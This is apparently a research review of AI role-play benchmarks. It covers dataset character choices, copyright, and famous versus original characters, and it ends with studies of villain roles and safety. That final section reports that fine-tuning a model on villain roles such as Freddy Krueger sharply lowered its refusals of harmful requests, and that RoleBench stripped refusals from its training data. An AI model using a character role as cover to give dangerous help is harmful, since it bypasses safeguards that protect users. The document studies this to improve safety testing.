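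Some evidence suggests that the cultural mix of characters in the training data affects how well a model role-plays. Wang, Peng and colleagues trained a bilingual model on their five Chinese roles together with either five or 95 English ones. They scored its answers by how much the wording overlapped with reference answers. On the Chinese roles, the model averaged 43.9 when trained with five English roles and 37.2 when trained with 95, compared with 45.7 for a model trained on the Chinese roles alone.

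Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the small share of Chinese material, much of which uses expressions from ancient Chinese. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score on English roles also fell, from 39.9 with five English roles to 34.0 with 95. The experiment did not measure safety.

For an English-language platform like Character.AI, "too Western" is an imprecise criticism of these datasets, which mainly lack characters from Japanese animation and games. *The Oscars of AI Theater*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, lists video games among the sources of role-play data, but none of the datasets in the table draws mainly on them, and the one that concentrates on anime has 32 characters. Adding heroes from classical Chinese novels to a list of Hollywood roles would make it less Western without bringing it much closer to what Character.AI's users choose. A Chinese platform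 would need its own comparison, and CharacterBench might do better there.

### Why designers choose media characters

Designers have good reasons for using media characters, at least when they want to measure acting.

Published works provide facts against which a judge can check a model's answers. When Wang, Peng and colleagues asked several models to name Jack Sparrow's most prized possession, two said his ship, the *Black Pearl*, and two said his compass. Anyone who has seen the films can argue about which answer is right. An original character has only the facts in its profile, and a short profile leaves most questions unanswered. Even Zhou and colleagues, who wanted a wide range of characters, tested factual accuracy only on 105 celebrities, whose profiles they filled in from the Chinese online encyclopaedia Baidu Baike.

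Published works also contain plenty of dialogue. RoleBench's prompts for GPT-4 include the five exchanges from the script most relevant to the question, so the model has real lines to imitate. In CoSER's test, a model recreates a scene from a book by playing each character in turn, and a judge compares the result with the original conversation. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that dialogue written by a language model is less faithful to the character, and that human-written dialogue is expensive and hard to produce in large amounts.

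A famous character is also easier to judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that AI judges may lack the knowledge to assess a particular character. One solution is to use expert knowledge. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) used 126 novels, with character analyses that experts had written for the study-guide website SuperSummary. These analyses give the test a reliable answer key, but they also limit it to novels that have a study guide. The selection left out biographical novels and other works about real historical figures.

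Some researchers who use media characters also point out the drawbacks. Occhipinti and colleagues note that film scripts are available online, so a model's training data may include PRODIGy's dialogues. To control for this, they had GPT-4o mini write biographies for 100 new characters, all ordinary people. *PersonaArena* (2026) objects that fictional characters often have exaggerated traits that real people lack.

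Zhou and colleagues tested whether benchmarks built on fiction rank models correctly for other characters. Ten people each held long conversations in Chinese with ten models, using two characters, and scored the models. Zhou and colleagues then compared the resulting ranking with those from three benchmarks. In the table, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means the order tends to reverse.

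| Benchmark | Fictional characters | Other characters |
|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval | 0.19 | −0.34 |
| SocialBench | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| CharacterBench | 0.83 | 0.53 |

All three benchmarks' scores matched human judgments more closely for fictional characters than for celebrities and everyday figures. For celebrities and everyday figures, the two older benchmarks were close to useless, or worse. The test was small, with at most 20 characters and ten models, and Zhou and colleagues were comparing their own benchmark, CharacterBench, with its rivals. Since CharacterBench also did worse on the nonfictional characters, part of the gap may be because people agree less about how to play a friend or a psychologist. The test also measured overall quality rather than safety. Still, it gives a designer some reason to doubt that a ranking of models on film and book characters will hold for other kinds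 of characters.

### What safety studies inherit

Most of these reasons for choosing media characters matter little in a safety test. A judge can decide whether bomb-making instructions would work without knowing which character gives them. Judging harm that depends on a relationship, such as a possessive reply to a lonely user, does require some context, but a profile can supply it for an original character too. Only studies that also measure how faithfully a model portrays its character benefit much from a published source.

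Safety researchers nevertheless often start from the acting datasets, which are free, large and ready to use. *Beware of Your Po!* took its ten roles from RoleBench, including the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, who is probably the Po of the title. Those roles therefore come from a set that GPT-4 had already picked for fame and distinctive speech. Generalizing the study's safety findings to all AI characters requires assuming that neither quality affects the results.

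Yi and colleagues took the characters in Moral RolePlay from CoSER, so a villain could appear only if the book was on the Goodreads list, if Wang, Wang and colleagues could obtain its text, and if a model extracted a conversation in which the villain takes part. Yi and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how complete each scene was and discarded those that scored below 3 out of 5. Gemini sorted the characters into four moral levels: moral paragons (23.6% of the full dataset), flawed but good (46.3%), egoists (27.5%) and the few villains.

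CharacterBench includes a safety test whose design other researchers could copy. Zhou and colleagues wrote 900 harmful requests in nine categories, such as crime, insults and mental health. They also wrote 1,150 immoral traits and added them to the profiles of existing characters. A tester can therefore make a shop assistant or a friend cruel instead of using a famous villain. This lets researchers separate the effect of a character's wickedness from the effect of its fame, which they can't do with only a list of film villains.

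Training and test data sometimes come from quite different sources. *Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on RoleBench and tested it on CharacterBench, including its two measures of morality. The model was therefore trained on Hollywood characters and tested on characters written mostly by Chinese workers. This test is harder and more informative than one that uses the same kind of character for training and testing, but it can't show which source caused a bad score.

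These choices persist because each new method needs results that readers can compare with older ones. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains and tests models on CoSER and on a set of decisions by characters from 388 novels. *ACTOR* (November 2026) still uses CoSER's framework to test open-ended conversation. Neither is a safety study, but safety researchers then adopt the models and habits that come out of such work.

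Reusing a dataset can also bring in choices that have nothing to do with the characters. Wang, Wang and colleagues cut 110 sensitive conversations short and removed 602 messages from CoSER, a tiny share of the total but probably some of the messages most relevant to safety. Wang, Peng and colleagues deleted every RoleBench answer in which the model had refused a request. RoleBench therefore trains a model on thousands of answers and no refusals, which might weaken its safeguards whichever character it plays. If a model becomes less safe after this training, researchers can still compare roles, because the cleaning was the same for all of them, but they can't attribute the whole decline to the roles.

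## How copyright shapes the choice of characters

Most of the media characters in these research datasets are still under copyright, including Jack Sparrow, Shrek and the cast of *Game of Thrones*. Copyright could therefore contribute to the datasets' bias towards film and books. It affects what researchers can collect, what they can publish so that others can repeat a test, and which characters stay on the platforms. The evidence suggests that it limits publishing and platforms more than researchers' choice of characters.

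### What the law protects

Copyright protects the words of a script or novel but not its ideas. Anyone can write about a drunken pirate with a magic compass, but copying pages of dialogue from *Pirates of the Caribbean* generally requires permission or a legal exception. In the United States the main exception is fair use, which courts decide case by case.

In some countries, copyright also protects a character separately from the text. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, a US appeals court said that to be protected, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive. An English court ruled in 2022 that copyright protects Del Boy, the market trader in the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*.

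RoleBench uses characters chosen for their distinctive speech, so they are probably more likely than most to pass a copyright test like the American one. Many popular original characters on Character.AI, such as the school bully and the cold chief executive, are stock types that nobody owns.

Likeness rights, rather than copyright, cover a real person's name, face and voice. In the United States, these rights vary by state and mainly concern commercial use. A film role can involve both. Disney's 2025 deal licensing characters to OpenAI left out performers' likenesses and voices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025). A written profile of Jack Sparrow uses neither Johnny Depp's face nor his voice, so likeness rights matter for a text benchmark mostly when the character is a real person. Jun and colleagues write that adapting their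 method to real people would require explicit consent and stronger protections.

The fan wiki site Fandom publishes most of its text under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. Anyone can copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit the source and release their adaptation on the same terms. Some wikis on the site set other conditions. For example, Memory Alpha, which covers *Star Trek*, doesn't allow commercial use.

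The licence covers only what the fans wrote, since they can't give away a studio's rights. A fan guide can itself infringe copyright. In 2008 a US court blocked a book version of the Harry Potter Lexicon, a fan website, because it took too much of J. K. Rowling's writing.

### What researchers can collect

Several legal systems restrict republishing copyrighted text more than analysing it. EU law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and the UK has a similar exception for non-commercial research. Neither exception lets a researcher put a copied novel online.

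Dataset builders mostly describe limits on access. RoleBench, for example, uses publicly available scripts, although a script that is free to read online is not necessarily free to reuse. CoSER lacks 229 of the 1,000 books on its list. Copyright may explain some of these gaps, because a protected book rarely has a free legal copy, but some books may have had no usable digital edition. Copyright didn't keep out recent bestsellers in general. For example, Yi and colleagues' villain test took Joffrey Baratheon from CoSER, and he comes from a series of novels that began in 1996 and whose author is still alive.

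### What researchers can publish

Jun and colleagues give the clearest account of how copyright affects a release. They took Fandom pages for 109 characters and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise each one in 28 fields, such as goals and morality. They say in their ethics statement that they release only "the minimum derived, structured metadata needed for research" and do not reproduce copyrighted text word for word. They credit their sources and expect anyone who reuses the data to follow the relevant licences.

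Another team can give these profiles to a new model and compare the results, which is the kind of repetition benchmarks need most. Checking the profiles is harder, because someone who suspects that a summary has made a villain too mild needs the original page, which fans may have since rewritten. Fandom keeps old versions of its pages, so researchers can largely solve this problem by recording which version they used.

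Summaries also leave out the scenes. Because their profiles contained no scenarios for CoSER's test, Jun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones for the characters, who came from published works.

Wang, Peng and colleagues were less restrictive and announced that all of RoleBench's resources were publicly available. Most of the dataset is only loosely based on the scripts. About 88% of its samples are answers to general questions, which GPT-4 wrote in a character's voice. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest, which concern the character's own knowledge and history, using character descriptions and passages of script. Copyright doesn't usually cover a way of speaking, so the general answers are probably safer to share, although they can include catchphrases and other borrowed lines.

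### What rights holders have removed from platforms

In late September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which obtained the letter, Disney objected to chatbots based on its classic films, Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel. It accused the company of breaking copyright and trademark law. A Character.AI spokesperson replied that users had made the characters and that the company had removed them.

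Herrera (2026), in *Infringement Through Imitation*, writes more cautiously that the company "allegedly" removed all of them. Users can also create new versions, so the removal may not have lasted.

Disney's complaint was partly about safety. Its letter cited research by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, which had found grooming and emotional manipulation in chats with accounts registered to children. If rights holders are more likely to report characters that behave badly, removals could lower the platform's unsafe-answer rate between two tests even though the model is the same.

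Both of the large Character.AI datasets predate the letter, so they include Disney characters that may since have gone. The effect on the overall mix was probably small. None of the five most popular fandoms in Lee and Joseph's data belongs to Disney, and neither does any of the ten most-used characters. Suppose that 67% of public characters came from fandoms and that Disney owned a tenth of those. Removing them all would reduce the fandom share only to about 65%:

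(0.67 − 0.067) / (1 − 0.067) ≈ 0.65

A similar demand from the owners of popular anime would have a much larger effect, because animated series account for 39% of interactions with fandom characters. The mix of characters on a platform therefore depends partly on which companies complain.

### Courts and licensing deals

It is still unclear whether US law requires platforms to remove these characters. Herrera argues in a law journal article that chatbots of copyrighted characters most likely infringe, and that the platform should be liable because it generates, distributes and controls them.

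In the closest major case, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, an image generator. On 29 September 2026 a judge approved terms for Midjourney to hand over the data it used to train its models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The court had not yet decided Midjourney's request to dismiss the claim that it contributed to infringement by its users.

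That request relies on *Cox v. Sony*, which Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) describes as a dispute over a broadband provider's liability for its customers' file sharing. The Supreme Court limited such liability in March 2026. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that companies can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement. A character platform could use the same defence as Midjourney, since its users create most of the characters. The defence would help little if a court accepted Herrera's view that the platform itself infringes.

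Character.AI did settle several lawsuits in 2026, but Dupré reports that those were about self-harm and suicide.

After Disney's letter, Character.AI said it wanted to help rights holders bring their characters to the platform. In December 2025, Disney announced a deal with OpenAI that included a three-year licence for more than 200 characters and a $1 billion investment in the company. The licence covered short videos made with OpenAI's Sora, so it gave users no new characters to talk to. OpenAI decided to close Sora in March 2026, and the two companies began winding down the partnership, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

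In September 2026 Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer. Character.AI announced the move in *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026), writing that Anand expected some of its technical staff to follow. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, Disney has since won a $20 million licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property in the bankruptcy auction, subject to court approval. The licence covers Character.AI's property, so it doesn't put Disney's characters back on the platform.

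Other entertainment companies are also buying the technology. WildBrain, which makes children's programmes, bought the AI company behind *Hey Peppa Pig* for $11 million in upfront cash, plus shares and up to $58 million in later payments, as Lang reports in *WildBrain Acquires Kids GenAI Company Personality AI* (2026). If rights holders start offering official characters in their own apps, a sample from Character.AI won't include them. Those characters would probably have stricter profiles than the fan-made versions, so their safety results could be quite different.

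### Does copyright cause the bias?

Researchers' role-play datasets contain many characters from recent franchises. If fear of copyright had determined their choices, they would have favored characters that are out of copyright, such as Sherlock Holmes and the Greek gods. In their ethics statement, Jun and colleagues discuss intellectual property but don't mention leaving out any character because of it.

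The availability of easy-to-use text also explains the shortage of anime and game characters better than copyright does. Copyright can protect a Hollywood film, a Japanese series and a video game, so the law alone gives no reason to prefer the film. But large collections of film scripts are available online with the speakers already marked, whereas a game's dialogue may be spread over thousands of separate files.

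Copyright could still affect the choice of characters indirectly, in ways that publications don't reveal. Researchers rarely list the characters they considered and dropped, and a university's lawyers might have ruled some out before the work began. Rights holders may also tolerate free copies of old film scripts more than free copies of a new game's dialogue.

Copyright probably does more to preserve the bias than to create it. A team that wants a new set of anime characters has to find the source text, work out what it can legally share and perhaps publish only summaries. Reusing RoleBench or CoSER is much easier and keeps the results comparable with older ones.

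### Alternatives and their own biases

Designers can avoid some of these problems by changing the characters they use or the material they publish. Each option makes the test easier to share but changes which characters it includes.

| Option | What others can obtain | Likely new bias |
|---|---|---|
| Public-domain characters | Profiles and full source text | Mostly old novels, plays and folklore |
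| Summaries of protected works | Profiles, but not the source text | Loses scenes and whatever the summariser omits |
| Renamed characters | Profiles, if they differ enough from the original | The model may not recognise the character |
| Commissioned characters | Everything, if the contract allows it | Reflects the tastes of the writers or the model |

In the United States, works published in 1930 or earlier are now in the public domain. A benchmark can therefore use Dracula and Sherlock Holmes without permission, but copyright will protect Katsuki Bakugo, who first appeared in 2014, for decades. A benchmark limited to public-domain characters would resemble what Character.AI's users choose even less than RoleBench does.

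Copyright also expires at different times in different countries. Hercule Poirot's first novel, from 1920, is free to use in the United States but not in Britain, where Agatha Christie's copyright lasts until the end of 2046. A model asked to play Sherlock Holmes may draw on recent television versions, parts of which are still under copyright, unless the profile ties it closely to the original stories.

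Summaries let a benchmark keep modern characters, but the model that writes the summaries can change what a safety test measures. Jun and colleagues used a Claude model to filter and normalise harmful content in their material, then spot-checked it by hand. This is a reasonable precaution for a public release, but it may also remove details that make a villain dangerous. A low rate of unsafe answers could then partly reflect the editing.

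Renaming a character offers limited legal protection. The makers of the 1922 film *Nosferatu* changed Count Dracula's name to Orlok, but Bram Stoker's widow still won in court, and the court ordered all copies destroyed. A benchmark designer who changes a character enough to avoid infringement may no longer be testing the famous character, especially since the name itself can affect how a model plays the part.

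Characters commissioned for a benchmark are the easiest to share. Designers can pay people to write them, as Zhou and colleagues did for most of CharacterBench, although some of those workers chose celebrities, which raises the question of likeness again. A model can also write them, and US law gives no copyright to text written entirely by a model.

Jun and colleagues generated 102 original characters to compare with the famous ones, but their method would also suit a benchmark designer who wanted to avoid copyrighted characters. They combined random traits and story genres, and had Claude score each combination for coherence. Another model used those that scored at least 8 out of 10 to write a story for every three characters. The coherence check produces tidy profiles, but it may exclude the contradictory or half-finished characters that people write on real platforms.

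## Whether a famous character is played differently from an original one

Renaming Jack Sparrow to avoid a copyright problem may also change how the model plays him, because the original name can lead the model to draw on lines and events that aren't in the profile. Reweighting can't correct for any effect of familiarity, meaning whether the model learned about a character in training.

The evidence so far suggests that familiarity makes little difference to how well a model plays a character with a long profile. The effect of familiarity on how often the model gives unsafe answers is still unknown.

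### What a famous name adds

In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues distinguish facts that appear in a character's script from the general expertise such a person would have. In their example, a model playing Iron Man should know that he built his first suit while captive in a cave, and should also sound like someone who understands business and technology. The name "Iron Man" brings up both kinds of knowledge. For an original character called "Mafia Husband", the name brings up the conventions of mafia romance, but his creator has to write any personal history.

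A model's extra knowledge of a famous character helps most when the profile leaves gaps, but it could also override the profile. If a fan writes a gentle version of Sukuna, the villain from *Jujutsu Kaisen*, the profile contradicts most of what the model has learned about him, and the model may drift back to playing him as a villain.

Research on related problems shows that models often use knowledge their characters wouldn't have. *Character-LLM* (2023) warned that a model can spoil a performance by showing knowledge that doesn't fit the character's identity or era. It addressed this by training the model on scenes in which someone keeps asking the character about things it shouldn't know. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested personas from past eras who held some beliefs now known to be false. Under pressure, models with ordinary fine-tuning on a persona defended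 those beliefs only 14% of the time, often retracting them while still speaking in character. With deeper character training, the figure rose to 62% for Llama 3.3 70B and 42% for Qwen 3 8B.

Instructions may not be enough to stop a model from using such knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses 480 scenes, each containing something a character could not hear or understand. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used information from speech they couldn't hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, even though most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. The mistake stopped when the model received only what the character could observe.

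None of these studies compared famous characters with original ones, but they suggest that telling a model to ignore what it knows about Sukuna might not work. A benchmark designer can't remove him from the training data either, so the remaining options are to hide his name or use a different character.

### A comparison with matched profiles

Jun and colleagues made the most careful comparison, between 109 characters from famous works ("known") and 102 generated ones ("unknown"). The famous works include several anime series and games, so their selection resembles Character.AI's more than RoleBench's does.

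A Claude model summarised both groups in the same 28 fields, so the profiles are similar in form and detail. The known profiles average 622 words and 160 separate facts, and the unknown ones 551 words and 135 facts. Any benefit from the extra detail would go to the known characters.

GPT-4o also rated the morality of each profile from 1 to 10. Characters rated 5 or lower counted as immoral, which gave 105 immoral and 106 moral characters. Human annotators agreed with this classification 90% of the time on a sample of 40 profiles.

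Five models then played the characters in two tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. In PersonaGym, a character answers separate questions, and the score is the average of five ratings, each from 1 to 5. In CoSER's test, three characters from the same work act out a scene for 18 turns, and the judge deducts points for flaws such as behaviour that doesn't fit the profile. The maximum score is 100.

| Model | PersonaGym, unknown minus known | CoSER, unknown minus known | PersonaGym, immoral minus moral | CoSER, immoral minus moral |
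|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.07* | +2.77 | −0.35* | −6.00* |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.04 | +1.70 | −0.33* | −8.40* |
| Mistral-Small | −0.05* | +2.00 | −0.32* | −5.89* |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | +2.01 | −0.20* | −6.53* |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | +0.01 | +4.53* | −0.29* | −9.22* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

Familiarity hardly mattered on PersonaGym, where the largest difference was 0.07 points. On CoSER, all five models scored higher with unknown characters, by 1.70 to 4.53 points, but only DeepSeek's difference was significant.

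Jun and colleagues call the effect of familiarity negligible. That is fair for PersonaGym but a little too strong for CoSER, where the familiarity gap is a fifth to a half the size of the moral gap. But the agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all played the same characters.

The exact CoSER figures are also in some doubt. In the paper's detailed breakdown, DeepSeek's familiarity gap is 2.53 points instead of 4.53, Mistral-Small's is 3.34 instead of 2.00, and DeepSeek's moral gap is 5.22 instead of 9.22. The directions don't change, but the size of the only significant familiarity result on CoSER is uncertain.

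Human raters saw no consistent difference between known and original characters. They scored two models' portrayals of a fifth of the characters on a five-point scale. On PersonaGym, known characters scored 0.04 points higher with both models. On CoSER, they scored 0.11 points higher with one model and 0.06 lower with the other.

The length of the scene may matter more. When Jun and colleagues varied it from 6 to 24 turns, portrayals of known characters got worse as the scene went on, while those of unknown characters held steady or improved. Their explanation is that a long scene gives the model plenty of material about an unknown character, whereas its existing ideas about a famous one compete with the story. They also found that Qwen3-8B's attention to its own earlier output was higher when it played known characters. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes an answer, so this result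 supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Moral character matters more than fame

The moral gap was significant for every model in both tests, but the two tests measure different things.

On PersonaGym, nearly all of the gap comes from one of the five ratings, control of toxic language. Immoral characters scored 1.22 to 1.88 points lower on it, and the other four ratings differed by at most 0.14. A convincing villain who insults people loses points for toxicity, so this gap is poor evidence that models play villains badly.

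CoSER has no toxicity rating and gives better evidence of poor acting. Its rating for fidelity to the profile was 5.0 to 11.3 points lower in scenes with mostly immoral characters.

Jun and colleagues then edited the profiles to see what caused the differences. To test familiarity, they paired each known character with the most similar unknown one and swapped their names, ages, genders, origins and appearances. An invented detective might get Sherlock Holmes's name and looks but keep the same temperament, relationships and goals. In tests on two models, PersonaGym scores fell by 0.11 to 0.18, whichever group the profile came from, and CoSER scores changed by about one point at most.

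This is the study's closest test of whether a famous name overrides the profile, because the unedited profiles of known characters followed the published works and so didn't conflict with the names. The small changes suggest that the name mostly doesn't override the profile, at least when the profile is long. But the study paired similar characters, so the contradictions were mild. A profile that described Sukuna as gentle would be a harder test.

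To test the effect of morality, the researchers rewrote everything except the characters' personal details so that moral characters became immoral and immoral ones became moral. Making moral characters immoral lowered their CoSER scores by 22.17 points with Qwen3-235B and 19.89 with DeepSeek. Making immoral characters moral raised scores by only 3.47 and 1.79 points, respectively.

The rewriting itself probably caused part of the drop in scores. With Qwen3-235B, characters rewritten to be immoral scored 15.89, far below the 29.66 of characters who were immoral from the start. A kind character may be less coherent after a model reverses its profile. Changing only the field for moral principles still lowered the moral characters' scores by 11.55 and 12.77 points, but this edit can also leave a profile that contradicts itself.

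Jun and colleagues also compared OLMo-3.1-32B before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one people prefer. On CoSER, the average score rose from 19.70 to 25.42 for moral characters and from 15.37 to 17.79 for immoral ones, so the gap grew from 4.3 points to 7.6. Fidelity to the profile barely changed for moral characters but fell from 13.44 to 7.01 for immoral ones. Most of that loss remained after a later stage of training on tasks such as maths and coding.

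This fits the view of Yi and colleagues that safety training weakens models' portrayals of villains. Safety training can't be the whole cause, since a gap existed before preference training. Immoral characters may also be harder to play because their scenes involve more conflict and manipulation.

### Hiding the character's name

Harry Potter and an invented wizard may differ in ways other than fame, which makes it hard to compare how models play them. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, avoided this problem by having models play the same character with and without its name. They replaced the name with a placeholder throughout the prompt but kept the names of other characters. After the model answered, they restored the real name so that the judge could not tell from the name which version it was scoring.

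The table gives three models' average scores for consistency with the character on CharacterEval, a dataset of 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts. A scoring model trained for that benchmark rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. Hiding the name lowered 31 of the 36 scores across the 12 qualities that CharacterEval measures, but only five of these drops were significant, all of them GPT-4o's. These results support the claim that a name usually helps a little and helps some models more than others. That is weaker than Peng and Chen's conclusion that names carry significant information for models.

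They also used RoleAgentBench, which has 54 roles from Chinese and English scripts. There, GPT-4o mini compared pairs of answers, and the versions with names won more often. However, its prompt included the character's name and an instruction to prefer answers with more knowledge and memories related to the role. That rule favours a model that recognises the character, even if it follows the profile no better.

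A better description may make up for a missing name. Peng and Chen had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as the unnamed character, then added the resulting four-letter personality type to the prompt. GPT-4o's consistency score rose from 2.801 to 2.975 on the 43 characters tested. That gain is nearly twice the drop from hiding the name, although the two sets of characters differ. The other two models changed little. The personality type came from the model's own answers, so GPT-4o improved without any new facts about the character.

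The experiment probably underestimates the effect of a name, because a model can often guess who it is playing without one. A profile that mentions friends called Ron and Hermione identifies Harry Potter. In one of the paper's examples, a model playing an unnamed Draco Malfoy still calls Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor".

### Established and invented characters in *FURINA*

*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that fame helps. Its benchmark has 20 test characters, half English and half Chinese. In each language, five are "established" characters from published works and five are "synthesized" characters invented with language models.

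The researchers put these characters into scenes from well-known books. For example, they put Miles Ryan, a small-town sheriff from a Nicholas Sparks novel, on the whaling ship in *Moby-Dick*. At chosen points in the conversation, the model under test and GPT-4.1 both write the character's next line. GPT-4.1 then judges which line is better on one quality, such as use of context or conversational ability. The tested model gets three points for a strong win, one for a moderate win, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss. The final score is the percentage of possible points earned, so a model that always tied would score about 17.

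Established characters scored higher with all 12 models in both languages. The gap ranged from 0.04 to 19.02 points in English and from 2.93 to 17.24 in Chinese. It was usually larger when a model reasoned before answering:

| Model | English gap, no reasoning | English gap, reasoning | Chinese gap, no reasoning | Chinese gap, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 15.13 |
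| Qwen3-32B | 4.36 | 11.92 | 8.70 | 17.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.47 | 12.43 | 8.24 | 15.49 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.58 | 11.42 | 10.31 | 9.65 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they already know about a character and less on the details in the prompt. If so, a character's familiarity could matter more for newer models, many of which reason by default.

One reason for caution is that the scores compare each model with GPT-4.1, which also plays both kinds of character. If GPT-4.1 is especially good at invented characters, every other model will appear worse at them.

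The invented characters are also strange. The English ones include Memnos, a seven-foot crystalline being who communicates through thought-images, and Zero, a fugitive who cannot feel emotion. In one example, Zero tells a crying girl that feelings are "an inefficient data stream". The judge marks the line down for being emotionally distant, although Zero should sound that way. An invented teacher or flatmate might not have lost those points.

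With only five characters in each group, one or two like Zero can shift the average a lot. The benchmark contains more than 7,000 test lines, but extra lines from Zero don't show how models play other invented characters.

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Two found only small differences on five-point scales. Jun and colleagues found that scores differed by at most 0.07 with the character's familiarity, and Peng and Chen found that hiding the character's name lowered average scores by at most 0.09. CoSER and FURINA conflict more substantially, since unknown characters did somewhat better in CoSER and established ones did clearly better in FURINA.

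Profile length doesn't explain that conflict well. Miles Ryan's profile in *FURINA* runs to about 400 words, which is shorter than Jun and colleagues' profiles but still detailed. Length could matter a great deal when profiles are very short, and Jun and colleagues say their result may not hold for sparser ones. Many Character.AI creators write little beyond a name and a greeting, so a famous name probably affects the portrayal more there than in any of these experiments.

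The tasks differ more, since Jun and colleagues had scenes written specially for each group of characters, whereas Wu and colleagues put their characters into other people's books. A model might play a familiar sheriff on a whaling ship more easily than it would play a crystalline being there, because it was trained on far more writing about people like him.

The judge's knowledge could push the results in either direction. CoSER's judge looks for flaws, and if it has detailed knowledge of Harry Potter, it may find more of them in his lines than in an unfamiliar character's. *FURINA*'s judge picks the better of two lines, and one of its five criteria rewards knowledge of fictional universes, which a model can show more easily when playing a character from a real book. This is a guess, since neither study tested it. Researchers could check by hiding the character's name from both the judge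 and the model, and telling the judge to use only the profile.

The matched profiles and the hidden-name test deserve more weight than *FURINA* because they better isolate the effect of familiarity. With a detailed profile, fame probably changes the quality of a performance only slightly.

### What this means for safety tests

No published study appears to compare how often models give unsafe answers to the same requests when playing famous and original characters. The studies above mainly measure how faithfully a model portrays a character, which can stay the same while safety changes. A model could play Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, and an invented chemist equally well, but give a usable drug recipe when playing only one of them.

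The closest thing to a safety comparison is the toxicity rating in Jun and colleagues' PersonaGym results, where known and unknown characters differed by at most 0.15 points out of 5. The two Qwen models were slightly more toxic as unknown characters, and the other three showed almost no difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the rating covers toxic language, not dangerous help. PersonaGym's questions are also tailored to each character, so the two groups did not face the same ones.

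Jun and colleagues ran a separate safety check on CoSER conversations with two models, using the safety classifier Llama Guard. With the models' normal settings, it flagged 0.22% to 0.30% of lines from immoral characters and at most 0.08% from moral ones. The paper doesn't break these figures down by familiarity. The characters were talking to each other, with no user trying to get harmful content from them.

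Comparing results from separate studies can't show whether models play famous characters differently from original ones. Every companion in *CompanionSafe* is original, and *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* found that 35.7% of responses from two generic Character.AI partners were harmful. Neither study includes famous characters, and if either one's unsafe rate differed from that of a film-villain benchmark, the difference could come from the requests, the models or the judges as well as from fame.

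The original characters in these experiments are also unlike many that people use, because language models wrote them. One of *FURINA*'s invented characters is called Dr. Elara Voss, and "Elara" and "Voss" both turn up often in AI-written fiction. Characters like these may be new to a model but still close to what it would write by default. These studies can't show whether the rougher characters that people write would be more or less safe.

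A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give a model the same harmful requests while it plays the same characters with and without their names, using both full and one-line profiles, and count the unsafe answers. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes 300 suitable character profiles in a shared format, 240 original and 60 based on existing media. The original profiles borrow themes and relationship tensions from online communities, which should make them more like what users write. The project measures role-play quality, and its reviewers screened for designs that mainly test refusal, so researchers would still have to add the harmful requests.

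## How villains and exaggerated personalities change safety scores

How well a model plays a character depends more on the character's morality than on its fame. The effect of morality on safety is less clear, because the main studies of villains measured different things and prepared their models in different ways.

### Training a model on one role

*Beware of Your Po!* reports the largest effect. The researchers trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, each on one English role from RoleBench, whose characters GPT-4 had picked for their distinctive speech. They then gave each copy AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions and had GPT-4o check whether each answer explicitly rejected the request.

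The original model refused 98.46% of the requests, and the trained copies refused 74.78% on average. Their role-play score, which measures how closely the wording matches reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32.

The paper gives refusal rates on harmful requests for four individual roles:

| Role | Researchers' label | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger | Negative | 23.5% |
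| Gaston (*Beauty and the Beast*) | Negative | 44.7% |
| Stephen Hawking | Positive | 88.9% |
| Queen Catherine | Positive | 94.0% |

The researchers conclude that the more villainous a role is, the more safety the model loses. These four roles fit that pattern, but they come from a group of only ten (four positive, four negative and two complex) that the researchers used to test a remedy. The researchers sorted the roles by hand and warn that some labels may be wrong. Ten roles are enough to show that roles differ greatly, but too few to estimate reliably how much villainy matters across all 95.

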